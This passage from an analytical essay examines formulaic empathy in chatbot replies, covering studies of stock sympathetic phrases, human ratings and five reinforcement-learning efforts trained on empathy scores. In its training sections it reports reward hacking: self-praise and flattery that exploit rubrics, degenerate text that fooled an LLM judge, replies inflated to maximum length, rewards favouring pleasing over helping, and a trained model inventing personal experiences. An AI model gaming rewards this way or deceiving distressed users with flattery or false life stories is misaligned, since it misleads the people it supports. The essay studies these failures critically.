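After the opening, the pattern allows the seven tactics in any order, because each letter belongs to either `[AIP]` or `[VXER]` and any sequence of them splits into alternating blocks of the two kinds. Only a question, an offer of help or a self-disclosure can break the match after that point. The rates are therefore good evidence that models open in a standard way and then keep to a narrow set of tactics, but little evidence of the order those tactics follow.

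Most of the gap in the second study comes from the opening. The part of the pattern up to the first `[AIP]+` matches 62% to 88% of the models' replies but only 11.7% of the Reddit comments. Many of those commenters presumably began with a personal story, which the pattern has no letter for. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that a model claiming personal experience might strike people as strange or deceptive, so some of the difference reflects a limit most users would want chatbots to have.

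The comparison has other weaknesses:

- The researchers developed the pattern on the first study's replies and present it as a template for models' text. They did not look for a separate one that might describe Reddit comments. The second study does show that the pattern carries over to newer models.
- The human writers changed completely between the studies, from paid writers asked to reply as a close friend to strangers whose comments had won votes. How often each tactic appeared correlated only weakly between the two groups (0.37), against 0.85 to 0.89 between older and newer models of the same family.
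- All the models had a limit of 150 words, while the people had none. The limit may have pushed the models towards a compact, standard shape, although GPT-4 Turbo often ignored it and averaged 234 words, the same as the psychology-trained writers.
- Claude's marking in the second study was imperfect. When the team tested it on the human-annotated replies, its average accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) was 0.70, and for validation it was 0.59.
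- Some of the paid writers may have used AI. If so, the true match rate for people in the first study is below 40%.

The comparison is also uneven because each model's replies came from a single source, while the Reddit comments came from many people. If one person had written all 1,000 comments, that person's habits would have shown up too, and anyone who always turns to the same friend hears that friend's habits. But millions of people use the same chatbot, and these six models were similar enough that switching between them wouldn't have added much variety.

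The reply to the gamer fits the template even though it mentions the game, the rage and the self-harm. Reply A to the hospice message is all stock phrases, but it would not match the full pattern because its last sentence, "I'm here for you", counts as an offer of help. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare the effect of the models' replies to a predictable cadence rather than an automated voicemail message, since the replies usually refer back to what the person wrote.

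### Newer models

*HEART* (2026) covers more recent systems, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Twelve people and 16 models continued the same 300 emotional-support conversations, and the researchers sorted the replies into 15 counselling strategies. People used the strategies more evenly than the models did. The gap between the most-used and least-used strategy was 60 percentage points for people, 71 for the Llama models, 76 for Gemini and 80 for both GPT and Claude. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, and the researchers say the models' replies follow "a consistent template".

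These figures combine old and new models from each company, so they can't show whether GPT-5 is less formulaic than GPT-4o. Neither study includes a model released in 2026. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked on both.

*HEART* also included 20 conversations in which the person was angry, sceptical or refusing help. The models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. Human responders more often named the tension or set a boundary. Such a small sample is suggestive at best, but one would expect a fixed set of moves to cause trouble in these situations.

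### People rate the replies highly

Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 500 people to rate the replies from the first study for empathy on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the psychology-trained writers averaged 3.71. Length doesn't explain the difference, because Llama and Qwen wrote much shorter replies than the human writers and still scored higher.

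Other studies have also found an advantage for AI. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues, found one in all 19 effect sizes, with an average difference of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found an advantage for AI in 13 of 15 studies. In *HEART*, raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons with a human one and the human's in 35.8%, with the rest tied. Some of that study's authors work for Hippocratic AI, whose model ranked second in the study, though other companies' models also did well.

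The human replies in these comparisons are sometimes a weak baseline. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* summarises one of the best-known comparisons, between ChatGPT and doctors answering strangers on an online forum. Clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors may have been trying mainly to give correct information quickly, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a patient in front of them. The psychology-trained writers are a better comparison because they were paid and encouraged to give the best empathic response they could. They also lost, but by a smaller margin.

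Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains the high ratings. That is plausible, but they compared ratings by who wrote the reply, not by whether it fitted the template. About 40% of the human replies did fit it. If those scored as high as the models' replies and the rest scored lower, the explanation would be much stronger.

### The same words with an AI label

People rate AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when they believe a person wrote them. Rubin, Li and colleagues found this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, and were told that either a person or an AI had written them.

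The size of this penalty varies. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. On a five-point scale of overall quality, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 when labelled as human and 3.91 when labelled as AI, a difference that did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance. Even with the AI label, it scored higher than human advice labelled as human, which averaged 3.64. However, the GPT-4 advice may have contained fewer of the phrases that people associate with chatbots, because GPT-4 had been told to sound human and the researchers used only the 50 pieces that earlier readers had found most human.

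The label effect concerns what people take the words to mean. The words are identical under both labels, so the effect isn't evidence that people dislike templates. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy changes our expectations of the other person. When a friend sits down and listens, we learn that the friend is close to us and will probably help again. We learn much less of this from empathy that takes no effort to produce. On this account, even a chatbot reply that perfectly fit someone's situation would mean less to them once they knew a chatbot wrote it, and better wording couldn't fix that.

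### What a single rating misses

We can't detect a template from these ratings, because they are averages of scores that each depend on only one message and one reply. Suppose one model sends the same reply to a hundred people in different kinds of distress, and another writes each person a completely different reply. If every reply is rated 4.2, both models get the same average.

In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, each rater saw four to eight replies, written to different posts by a mix of unnamed people and models, so a rater who hated repetition would have had very little to notice. The researchers suggest that the cadence may not be apparent the first few times but "will become noticeable after multiple interactions", though they don't test this.

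Training with GRPO also fails to detect repetition across conversations, because it compares only replies to the same message. If a model opens a thousand conversations with "It's completely understandable", GRPO never compares one of those conversations with another.

### Do people tire of it?

The best evidence on repeated exposure comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions sound warmer and more eager for a relationship, and others colder and more formal.

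In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from people losing interest in the warm versions, and half from people growing to like the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers use in training overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

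A combined measure of feeling connected, feeling understood and believing that the AI was aware of one's thoughts also fell by 1.7 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. The warmer versions still scored about 10 points higher on it over the month. Some participants talked about personal and emotional matters and others about politics. The emotional conversations were more likeable and engaging at first, but much of that advantage wore off, and over the month people found them 4.3 points less helpful than the political ones.

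This is consistent with sympathetic phrases losing their effect with repetition, but also with other explanations. Kirk and colleagues varied humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, but did not measure how repetitive the replies were. People also came to feel less understood by the cold versions, which suggests that part of the decline came from novelty wearing off. Giving the model access to a person's earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, which is discouraging for anyone who expects memory to fix formulaic replies, at least for a model of that generation.

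Other long-running studies suggest the opposite. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), perceived empathy rose by 34.7% among the participants assigned to use an AI agent, 25.8 percentage points more than in the comparison group. It rose most for ChatGPT, which had started lowest, so some participants may just have discovered that it could discuss feelings. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful with each session, whether or not the researchers had personalised it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared an emotional experience with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

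People can also keep returning to a chatbot they like less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month even as the warm versions became less engaging. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's phrases still comfort people. None of these trials compared a formulaic chatbot with an equally warm but more varied one, so they cannot separate boredom with the template from boredom with the chatbot.

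### Complaints, and OpenAI's response

Some users do mind. By early 2026, ChatGPT often told users to take a breath or assured them they weren't broken. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, users on Reddit said they felt "infantilized" because its replies treated them as if they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled their subscriptions. 9to5Mac noted that the formulaic responses had inspired memes. Eastwood (2026), in *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, complained that asking AI to stop only made it snivel.

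People who post complaints aren't a representative sample, and not everyone agrees with them. Caddy (2026), in *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, dislikes the validating tone but found users who love it. Many of the complaints are also about unrequested reassurance, which is a different problem from repetition, because being told to "take a breath" is annoying even the first time if one is already calm.

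In March 2026, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), concedes that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the old model begins with "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI calls this statement unnecessary and unhelpful, and says the new model goes straight to the answer.

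The new model's answer begins by saying that many people struggle with dating in San Francisco, and that this usually isn't because something is wrong with them. In this example, OpenAI removed a stock phrase, but the model still gives the same reassurance in less theatrical words. Gueorguieva and colleagues would code both openings as validation, since their definition includes telling people that others often feel the same way.

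Further down, the new model tells the user that, based on how they talk about relationships, they tend to want authenticity, emotional connection, respect and depth. Almost anyone would accept that description. The same answer does include one specific detail, an upcoming move to New York. The user's question hadn't mentioned the move, so this detail presumably came from an earlier conversation.

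One example from a company's announcement can't show how the model behaves in general. TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'* gave both versions the same five prompts and found that the awkward caveats hadn't completely disappeared.

### What therapists noticed

Therapists have a different complaint. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) asked 17 licensed therapists to reply to two scripted clients, one with a family conflict over a relationship and one with depression and suicidal thoughts. The therapists then commented on chatbots' replies to the same messages. The chatbots were the versions available in May 2024.

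The therapists generally approved of ChatGPT's validation. When it called a situation really tough and the client's dismay understandable, one therapist thought it sounded very similar to what therapists would say. They objected instead to the advice, which they found generic and premature. "Gosh! I hate this response," one said about a suggestion to do relaxing activities and eat properly.

The researchers also found that therapists asked clients to elaborate 6.6 times on average, compared with 3.4 for chatbots. Chatbots offered reassurance 1.6 times, compared with 0.2 for therapists. Chatbots also affirmed clients more and made more suggestions, but they wrote an average of 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. Per thousand words, chatbots made fewer suggestions than therapists and affirmed clients slightly less, though they still reassured them about twice as often. The gap in requests for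 detail widened, with therapists making about 17 and chatbots about 2.

Therapists and chatbots named the client's emotions equally often, 1.4 times each. Grading them on "names the user's feelings" would therefore have shown no difference, while grading them on asking the client to say more would have shown a clear one. The study is small and the chatbots are old, but the result is consistent with the scarcity of questions in the Reddit replies. Those replies may also contain few questions because someone who writes only one reply has less reason to ask anything. But the chatbots in this study were having a conversation, and they still asked about half as often as the therapists.

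### The case for a well-liked template

Gueorguieva and colleagues describe their work as "descriptive, rather than prescriptive" and pass no judgement on the template. They think models may have found an effective set of behaviours that people could learn from. Two studies offer some support for this. In an experiment they cite, readers found peer supporters' messages more empathic when the supporters had an AI editor, and *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports that practice with a model improves people's own messages.

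A good nurse may begin every difficult conversation in much the same way, but each patient hears only their own conversation and is no worse off for the repetition. Similarly, someone who writes to a chatbot once, on a bad night, sees the template only once. Its predictability does them no harm and may prevent the blunt or careless remarks that tired people make. Many people also have no one else to write to late at night. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong describes being able to text an AI at two in the morning: "It's always available, it's never tired, it's always patient."

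The argument is weaker for someone who confides in a chatbot every day, and it leaves out effects on other people. Gueorguieva and colleagues worry that people may start to expect this form of empathy from their friends, who would then feel pressure to supply it. A three-week trial of 1,400 American adults found a related effect of flattering chatbots, which is stated in the paper's title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026).

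A more serious objection is that a templated reply can be pleasant to read and still prioritize the wrong thing. GPT-4 Turbo's reply to the gamer acknowledges the self-harm accurately, but only in half a sentence, and never asks how badly the person is hurt. It then suggests time limits, breathing exercises, jumping jacks and positive self-talk, and professional help comes last of its six suggestions.

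## What happened when models were trained on empathy scores?

The experiments on medical questions suggest that a model would quickly learn to express sympathy if training rewarded it. Between July 2025 and September 2026, five teams published results from training models on empathy scores. Their rewards ranged from written rubrics to the mood of a simulated user. Most of the teams reported that the model found an easy way to raise its score or settled into repetitive replies.

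### Rubicon: a filter for flattery

Huang and colleagues used their large collection of rubrics to train Rubicon-preview, a version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They consider creative and empathetic tasks especially prone to reward hacking. In early runs, which covered only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria.

The team looked through those runs for replies with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks they found, and wrote a filter for later training. The filter gives a score of zero to any reply that opens by praising the user's question, such as "This is a great question", or that includes praise of itself, such as a note saying that the response is well structured and comprehensive.

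Reply A to the hospice message would pass the filter. Under the filter's instructions, a language model isolates the first sentence and flags it only if it praises or affirms the question. A's first sentence, "I'm so sorry you're going through this", does neither, and A contains no claims about its own quality. Extending the filter to openings that affirm the user's feelings wouldn't catch A either, because its validation comes in the second sentence. A filter that searched the whole reply for validation would catch A, but it would also give zero to a reply that validated a feeling accurately and at the right moment.

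The team's remaining rubric, a softer one for empathetic tasks, should count against A if the judge can recognise a reply adapted to the user. But its criteria also include "linguistic sophistication" and "rhetorical artistry", which few people want from someone comforting them.

Another of the team's rubrics, for plain storytelling, treats any hint of artificiality as a significant failure. The model trained for this style described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps when asked when it had felt most alive. The original model said it had no personal experiences and asked about the user's. In a Chinese example, the trained model noted in its reasoning that it was an AI with no real experiences but could make up a story, then described being carried to school by a father who worked in a textile factory. This is harmless as creative writing, but a chatbot giving emotional support would deceive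 the user if it invented a dying father of its own to avoid sounding like a machine.

Rubicon-preview scored 79.55 on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, compared with 73.35 for the original model. Huang and colleagues say the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures comparing training with and without it. They also found that human ratings of the model's replies didn't consistently match its benchmark scores.

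### PEER: a penalty for repetition

A filter of this kind catches only the tricks someone has already noticed. In *PEER*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) penalised similarity instead. Their model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, reads a conversation, sometimes with a photograph of the person's face. Before replying, it writes out an analysis of the conversation, then a judgement of the person's emotional state, then a choice of support strategy.

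A reward model gives 0.5 points for each correct step, 0.5 for a final reply at least as good as a reference reply, and 1 for including all the required parts. The quality of the reply so accounts for only 0.5 of the 3 points. A model that analysed the hospice message perfectly and then sent Reply A would lose at most 0.5 points.

Late in training, the replies became increasingly repetitive. To counter this, the researchers adjusted the reward:

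adjusted reward = reward ÷ [(1 + τ × similarity to the history) × (1 + τ × similarity to the other replies)]

The program converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. A similarity of 1 means they match, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The other replies are the model's alternative answers to the same message. The factor τ rises from 0 to 1 with the average length of those answers, so that the penalty does not apply to short greetings. For replies as long as A and B, τ is almost exactly 1.

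Unlike the hospice rubric, this formula can reward a model for dropping a stock phrase. Suppose the model answers the hospice message three times with close variants of A and once with B, and every answer earns 3 points. If the variants are 0.9 similar to one another and 0.3 similar to B, each variant's average similarity to the other replies is 0.7, and B's is 0.3. Dividing the 3 points by 1.7 and 1.3 gives about 1.76 points for each variant and 2.31 for B.

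The history term can cancel this advantage. At the start of a conversation, the history is just the user's message, and B repeats much of its content. If B's similarity to the message is 0.6 and A's is 0.2, the final rewards are 1.44 for B and 1.47 for A. These similarities are invented, but a reply about someone's father and brother will usually resemble the message more than a stock phrase does. The term is more useful later in a conversation, because it discourages the model from repeating its own reassurances.

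Two LLM judges scored the model at each stage on a 100-point scale, reading five-round conversations with a simulated user. These are the results from the paper's 2026 revision:

| Version of the model | Diversity | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain prompt | 77.35 | 91.16 | 98.78 |
| Original model, told to follow the three steps | 61.32 | 87.25 | 93.28 |
| After training on example dialogues | 62.61 | 79.85 | 87.48 |
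| After reinforcement learning | 67.87 | 90.96 | 96.28 |
| After reinforcement learning with the penalty | 78.45 | 92.65 | 91.64 |

Reinforcement learning raised the diversity score from 62.61 to 67.87, though diversity may have peaked earlier in training and then declined. The penalty added more than 10 points. Safety fell by 4.6 points, possibly because good advice in a crisis should be predictable, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

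The diversity score doesn't measure whether different users get the same phrases, because the judges read one conversation at a time. Self-BLEU comes closer, because it measures how much wording a set of replies has in common. The penalty reduced it only from 0.156 to 0.151.

In the paper's main illustration, a person feels lost in an unfamiliar world and wishes they could embrace the changes. The fully trained model replies, "It's understandable to feel overwhelmed by all the changes", and suggests talking about a routine. The reply is almost the same as Reply A's second sentence, but it is still better than the original model's long answer, which recommends lighting a candle or humming a lullaby and closes with "No rush. No pressure. Just us."

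### Echo-N1: a different kind of judge

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an AI companion for the start-up NatureSelect. They used one reward for sounding human and another for empathy, and saw reward hacking with both.

For the first reward, the researchers initially asked a leading language model whether a person or a machine had written each reply. The reward kept rising while the replies became stranger. One, quoted in translation, denounces secular morality, calls the user a hero, and ends with "you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you."

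Gemini 2.5 Pro judged this text to be human with 95% confidence, explaining that the breakdown at the end resembled a person overcome by emotion. Its instructions had told it to look for templated phrasing, so an LLM judge can miss a formula even when asked to watch for one. On the team's ordinary test of telling human text from machine text, Gemini was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude 51%.

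Zhang and colleagues then trained their own judges, whose accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well they worked as rewards in training. One judge was given only the reply and correctly classified about 91% of both the ordinary examples and a set of hacked ones. But a model trained with it as the reward learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. A second judge, which was also given the conversation, detected only 31% of the hacked examples but worked much better as a reward.

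To train the second judge to use context, the researchers swapped the last user message between two conversations and left the replies in place. This is useful against replies that no longer make sense after the swap, but less so against "I'm so sorry you're going through this", which makes sense after almost any sad message.

To score empathy, the team first tried a scalar reward model, which gives each reply a number without written reasoning. They trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, and it scored the better one higher in 98% of test pairs. But when they used it as the reward for training the companion, the companion's replies grew until they hit the maximum length. The better replies in the reward model's training pairs had usually been longer, and it had learned to reward length itself.

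Two changes delayed this but did not prevent it. Rewarding a reply for beating a reference answer, instead of using its raw score, postponed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second change replaced the continuous reward with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply beat the reference answer.

The judge the team eventually chose also compared each reply with a reference and gave a yes-or-no verdict, but it wrote out its reasoning first. It picked the better reply in 93% of test pairs, less often than the scalar model did, yet the reward rose steadily without a sudden spike. The written reasoning may have helped, though the two judges also differed in their underlying model and training.

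A stable reward can still favor questionable replies. In one example, a student says that memorising for an exam is so hard that they are breaking down. The first candidate reply agrees that it must be overwhelming and asks whether the student is still memorising. The second says that just hearing about it causes a headache, calls memorising torture, and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge scored the first reply 3 out of 5 and the second 5. It objected to the question for drawing the student back to the task and praised the strong language for matching the student's distress.

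The student might well prefer the second reply. But a model rewarded this way could learn to match strong feelings with strong words, claim headaches it can't have, and avoid questions. In the hospice example, this reward would count in favor of Reply C, which matches the user's anger, and against Reply B, which asks what they want to talk about.

On the team's own test, in which language models simulated the users and judged the conversations, the trained model scored 72.57, compared with 14.77 for the original. On a separate test of memory, consistency and common sense, its score fell from 45.45 to 29.09 after the earlier training on example dialogues and ended at 34.55.

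### RLVER: the mood of a simulated user

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward from a simulated user who receives the support. A language model plays this user, with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and explains the change. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation.

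The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios of this kind. On a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 when it had to write out its reasoning before each reply, and to 61.7 when it replied directly. These results are from training with PPO, an alternative to GRPO.

No criterion required the model to acknowledge feelings, but models trained to reply directly tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Wang and colleagues report that models trained to reason before replying used more varied language and responded more closely to the situation. The difference may not be due entirely to reasoning, because the instructions for direct replies also called for brief, casual messages with interjections, and brevity alone could favor stock phrases.

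This reward may encourage pleasing people more than helping them. The training instructions tell the model to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, neither of which is the same as helping. Reply C might cheer up the person with the dying father more quickly than reply B, but the reward doesn't measure what happens if that person never speaks to their brother again.

The hidden intentions offer some protection. Some simulated users want practical advice, and a reply that misses what they want can lower their score. If the hospice user secretly hoped to find a way to ask their brother to visit, C would fail. Because the reward depends on the final score, a model can also risk an uncomfortable question early if it helps later. But the conversation ends in failure if the score falls to zero.

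In other cases, the task is only to please the user. The user in the paper's main case study has a hidden need for "sincere praise" and for signs that the other person is determined to support them, so a flattering reply counts as helpful by definition.

During training, praise became more common, as did a group of strategies that Wang and colleagues call deep empathy. In the best run, deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent, while advice and problem analysis remained rare. The researchers see this as a move away from shallow solutions, and say the reward kept the model from using advice as an easy shortcut. But praise takes no more effort than advice, and their deep empathy category includes restating the person's problem and agreeing with their view through self-disclosure, so some of the increase could be paraphrase and agreement.

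Training with a simulated user who was harder to please did not solve this. Models trained this way did worse, even when the test used the same demanding user. That user accepted 33.1% of the model's strategies, compared with 52.4% for the easier user, and revealed less about their needs. With reasoning, models trained with the demanding user scored 44.7 on that test, while models trained with the easier user scored 59.6. The researchers suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from.

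### CARE: a new rubric at every turn

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier training methods for rewarding the same things throughout a conversation. A person may want reassurance at first, understanding later, and practical help after that. Their method, CARE, uses a separate model to write a new rubric before each reply. Every rubric covers three dimensions:

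- Cognitive empathy is understanding the person's situation and helping them see it more clearly, which takes more than restating it.
- Affective empathy is recognising and validating the person's emotions without "exaggerated or formulaic displays of empathy".
- Proactive empathy is strengthening the person's ability to move forward, which takes more than advice or generic encouragement.

The rubric writer gives each dimension a weight, with the three weights adding up to 1, and writes specific criteria for each. An LLM judge scores the reply on every criterion. The reward is:

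(cognitive weight × average cognitive score) + (affective weight × average affective score) + (proactive weight × average proactive score)

Suppose the weights for the hospice message are 0.4 for cognitive empathy, 0.5 for affective and 0.1 for proactive. Generic criteria might ask whether the reply shows understanding, acknowledges feelings and offers encouragement. A judge might give Reply A scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, in that order, for a reward of 0.70, and Reply B scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.47.

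Specific criteria could instead cover whether the reply connects the quarrel to the father's dying, recognises what lies behind the anger, and lets the user choose what to deal with first. On these criteria, A might score 0, 0.3 and 0.1, for a reward of 0.16, while B might score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.56. B would still get the higher reward with equal weights. These invented numbers illustrate why specific criteria could matter more than changing the weights.

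Huang and colleagues' own comparison supports the same conclusion. On the simulated-user benchmark from RLVER, a model trained with six fixed criteria and varying weights scored 41.62. A model trained with varying criteria and equal weights scored 64.20, and one trained with both varying scored 91.41.

The rubric writer learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies in which human annotators had chosen the better one. Its rubrics then scored the human choice higher in 59.4% of 166 new pairs, up from 49.3% before any of this training. They scored it lower in 29.1% and tied the two replies in the rest.

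The most striking results come from EMPA, a benchmark that follows a simulated user through a whole conversation. The table compares the original model, RLVER, an earlier method called MICA, and a version of RLVER that uses CARE's reward. Each of the three columns shows scores from a different LLM judge.

| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 22.97 | 15.38 |
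| RLVER | 14.65 | 19.19 | 26.05 |
| MICA | 28.11 | 25.42 | 52.10 |
| RLVER with CARE's reward | 83.54 | 38.44 | 95.77 |

With Gemini as judge, CARE scored 83.54, compared with 28.11 for MICA, the strongest earlier method. With GPT-5.5 as judge, CARE scored 38.44 and MICA 25.42. CARE scored higher than MICA with all three judges, but the size of the gain varied greatly. CARE's highest score came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the same family as the judge used in training. CARE also takes its three dimensions from EMPA, so the training reward and the test share a view of good support. On EQ-Bench3, which doesn't use those dimensions, CARE beat the strongest earlier method by between 2.55 and 7.67 points.

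The table also suggests that RLVER's improvement may not carry over well to other benchmarks. Two judges scored it slightly below the original model on EMPA. On EQ-Bench3, it was about level with the original under GPT-5.5, at 32.00 to 32.10, and less than two points ahead under the other judges. It remained far ahead on its own benchmark, as one would expect if it had learned to please one particular kind of simulated user. But its score there was only 46.53 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, well below the 79.2 that its creators reported with a different judge, so the version tested may not have been their best.

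Human annotators also preferred CARE. Fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology compared replies from three models, with the models' names hidden, and chose the best. They picked CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This is encouraging, although the annotators were reading about other people's distress, not seeking support themselves.

Human annotators chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, whereas all three LLM judges scored MICA higher on both EMPA and the simulated-user benchmark. This may be partly because the annotators compared single replies, while those benchmarks use whole conversations. The disagreement matters because most of the evidence for all five training efforts comes from LLM judges. PEER's researchers also had people compare replies in 200 cases, and describe their model's performance as competitive. They gave the rival models the three-step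 prompt because those models' ordinary replies were "overly formulaic and easily distinguishable".

CARE may also teach a template of its own. On average, its rubrics give affective empathy the largest weight early in a conversation, and cognitive empathy overtakes it at around the eighth turn, which is the last turn of the training conversations. A model could learn to focus on feelings from the start and for most of the conversation, whoever the user is. But the weights also vary with the user's emotion, and CARE changed the two earlier methods in different ways. It made MICA's model ask more questions and RLVER's model paraphrase and advise less.

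### Which stage of training causes the template?

A model could learn formulaic sympathy from several sources. Its pretraining text contains condolence messages and advice forums. Developers then train it on example dialogues that may be full of validation. People who compare replies may prefer the ones that open with sympathy, and their choices shape later rewards. A grading rubric may also explicitly reward replies that acknowledge the user's feelings.

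These sources can reinforce one another, because a rubric can reward "your feelings are valid" only if an earlier stage has led the model to write it. It is still unclear which stage turns an occasional phrase into one that appears in almost every reply.

RLVER's models drifted towards stock phrases without an explicit criterion, which is the best evidence that formulaic empathy doesn't require one. But the simulated user was also a language model, and it could have rewarded acknowledgement without written instructions if its own training had taught it to respond well to reassurance. Deleting a criterion from a rubric would not remove a similar preference from the LLM judge.

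PEER shows that a prompt can make replies more uniform without further training. The researchers told four existing models to follow the three steps, and the diversity scores of all four fell. Qwen3's score fell the most, from 83.90 to 55.13. Perhaps following a set procedure for choosing a support strategy makes a model's replies more alike, whatever the model learned before.

The same project also offers some evidence that example dialogues can teach formulaic empathy. In the illustration about the unfamiliar world, the supporter's earlier messages already include "It's natural to long for those simpler times." A model trained on such conversations would learn to validate this way even if no rubric rewarded it. The researchers also found that when a language model rewrote dialogues to create more training data, the results converged on a single style, and they had to give the speakers different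 personalities to restore some variety. A developer who trains a new model on dialogues written by an older one could pass on the older model's template.

But PEER can't show how much its example dialogues contributed. Diversity was 62.61 after training on them, close to the 61.32 with the three-step prompt alone, and the dialogues taught the same three steps. Separating the effect of the dialogues from that of the steps would require training on the same conversations without the steps.

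Before CARE's rubric writer was trained on human preferences, it gave the most weight to cognitive empathy at every stage of a conversation. Afterwards, it gave the most weight to affective empathy in the early turns, which suggests that people preferred replies that attended to feelings early on. However, the annotators were choosing between replies written by language models, so they could only show which of those models' styles they preferred. The training also explicitly rewarded the rubric writer for giving the most weight to the dimension most prominent in the preferred reply.

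Training on preferences can reward traits that nobody meant to reward. In Echo-N1, the scalar reward model learned to score longer replies higher because the better replies happened to be longer. If the preferred replies in another dataset usually began with sympathy, a reward model might also learn to score that opening higher, even if people had chosen those replies for what came afterwards.

None of the five efforts can isolate the effect of pretraining, because all of them began with models already trained to hold conversations. RLVER argues that its starting model contained little empathetic material because it had no specialised training in emotional support, but general training as a helpful assistant could easily have taught it some stock phrases. To find out, researchers would have to give the same sad messages to one model after each stage of its training and count how often the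 phrases appear.

The effect of the acknowledgement criterion needs a separate test. In the closest comparison here, CARE replaced specific criteria with six fixed ones, and the score fell from 91.41 to 41.62. But this changed every criterion at once, and the score measures the simulated user's mood, not how often the model repeats itself to different people. A direct test would train two copies of the same model with the same judge and with rubrics that differ only in whether they include "acknowledges the user's feelings". If stock phrases became equally common in both copies, removing the criterion would do little to reduce them, and developers would have to change the starting model or the judge.

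## Where does validating a feeling become endorsing a belief?

Deleting the acknowledgement criterion would remove something that comforts people, so it's worth asking first how far a reply can safely go in affirming what someone says. It might affirm the person's feeling, their account of what happened, their moral judgment of it, or what they did or plan to do. Reply C to the hospice message affirms all four in 16 words.

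| What Reply C affirms | Its words | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling | "Of course you're furious" | The user is angry, and the anger makes sense from where they stand |
| The account | "He abandoned your dad" | The brother could have come and chose not to |
| The moral verdict | "abandoned", "you were right" | He had no good excuse |
| The action | "to cut him off" | The break will do more good than harm |

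The user is the best authority on their own anger, but they may know little more about the brother's reasons than the chatbot does, and nobody yet knows what the break will lead to. Reply C presents all of this as equally certain. The word "abandoned" also implies that the brother chose to be absent and was wrong to do so, and a reader can accept that judgment without noticing it.

### What therapists validate

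Marsha Linehan, in *Levels of Validation*, a training video for therapists, teaches validation as a series of six steps. Linehan created dialectical behaviour therapy, the treatment from which Pang and colleagues took their narrow definition. In plain words, the levels are:

1. Pay attention.
2. Tell the person what you have observed, without judging it.
3. Work out what is probably going on with them and say something about it.
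4. Show that you understand what caused it.
5. Acknowledge what is valid in it.
6. Treat the person as an equal, who has made the kind of mistake that other people make too.

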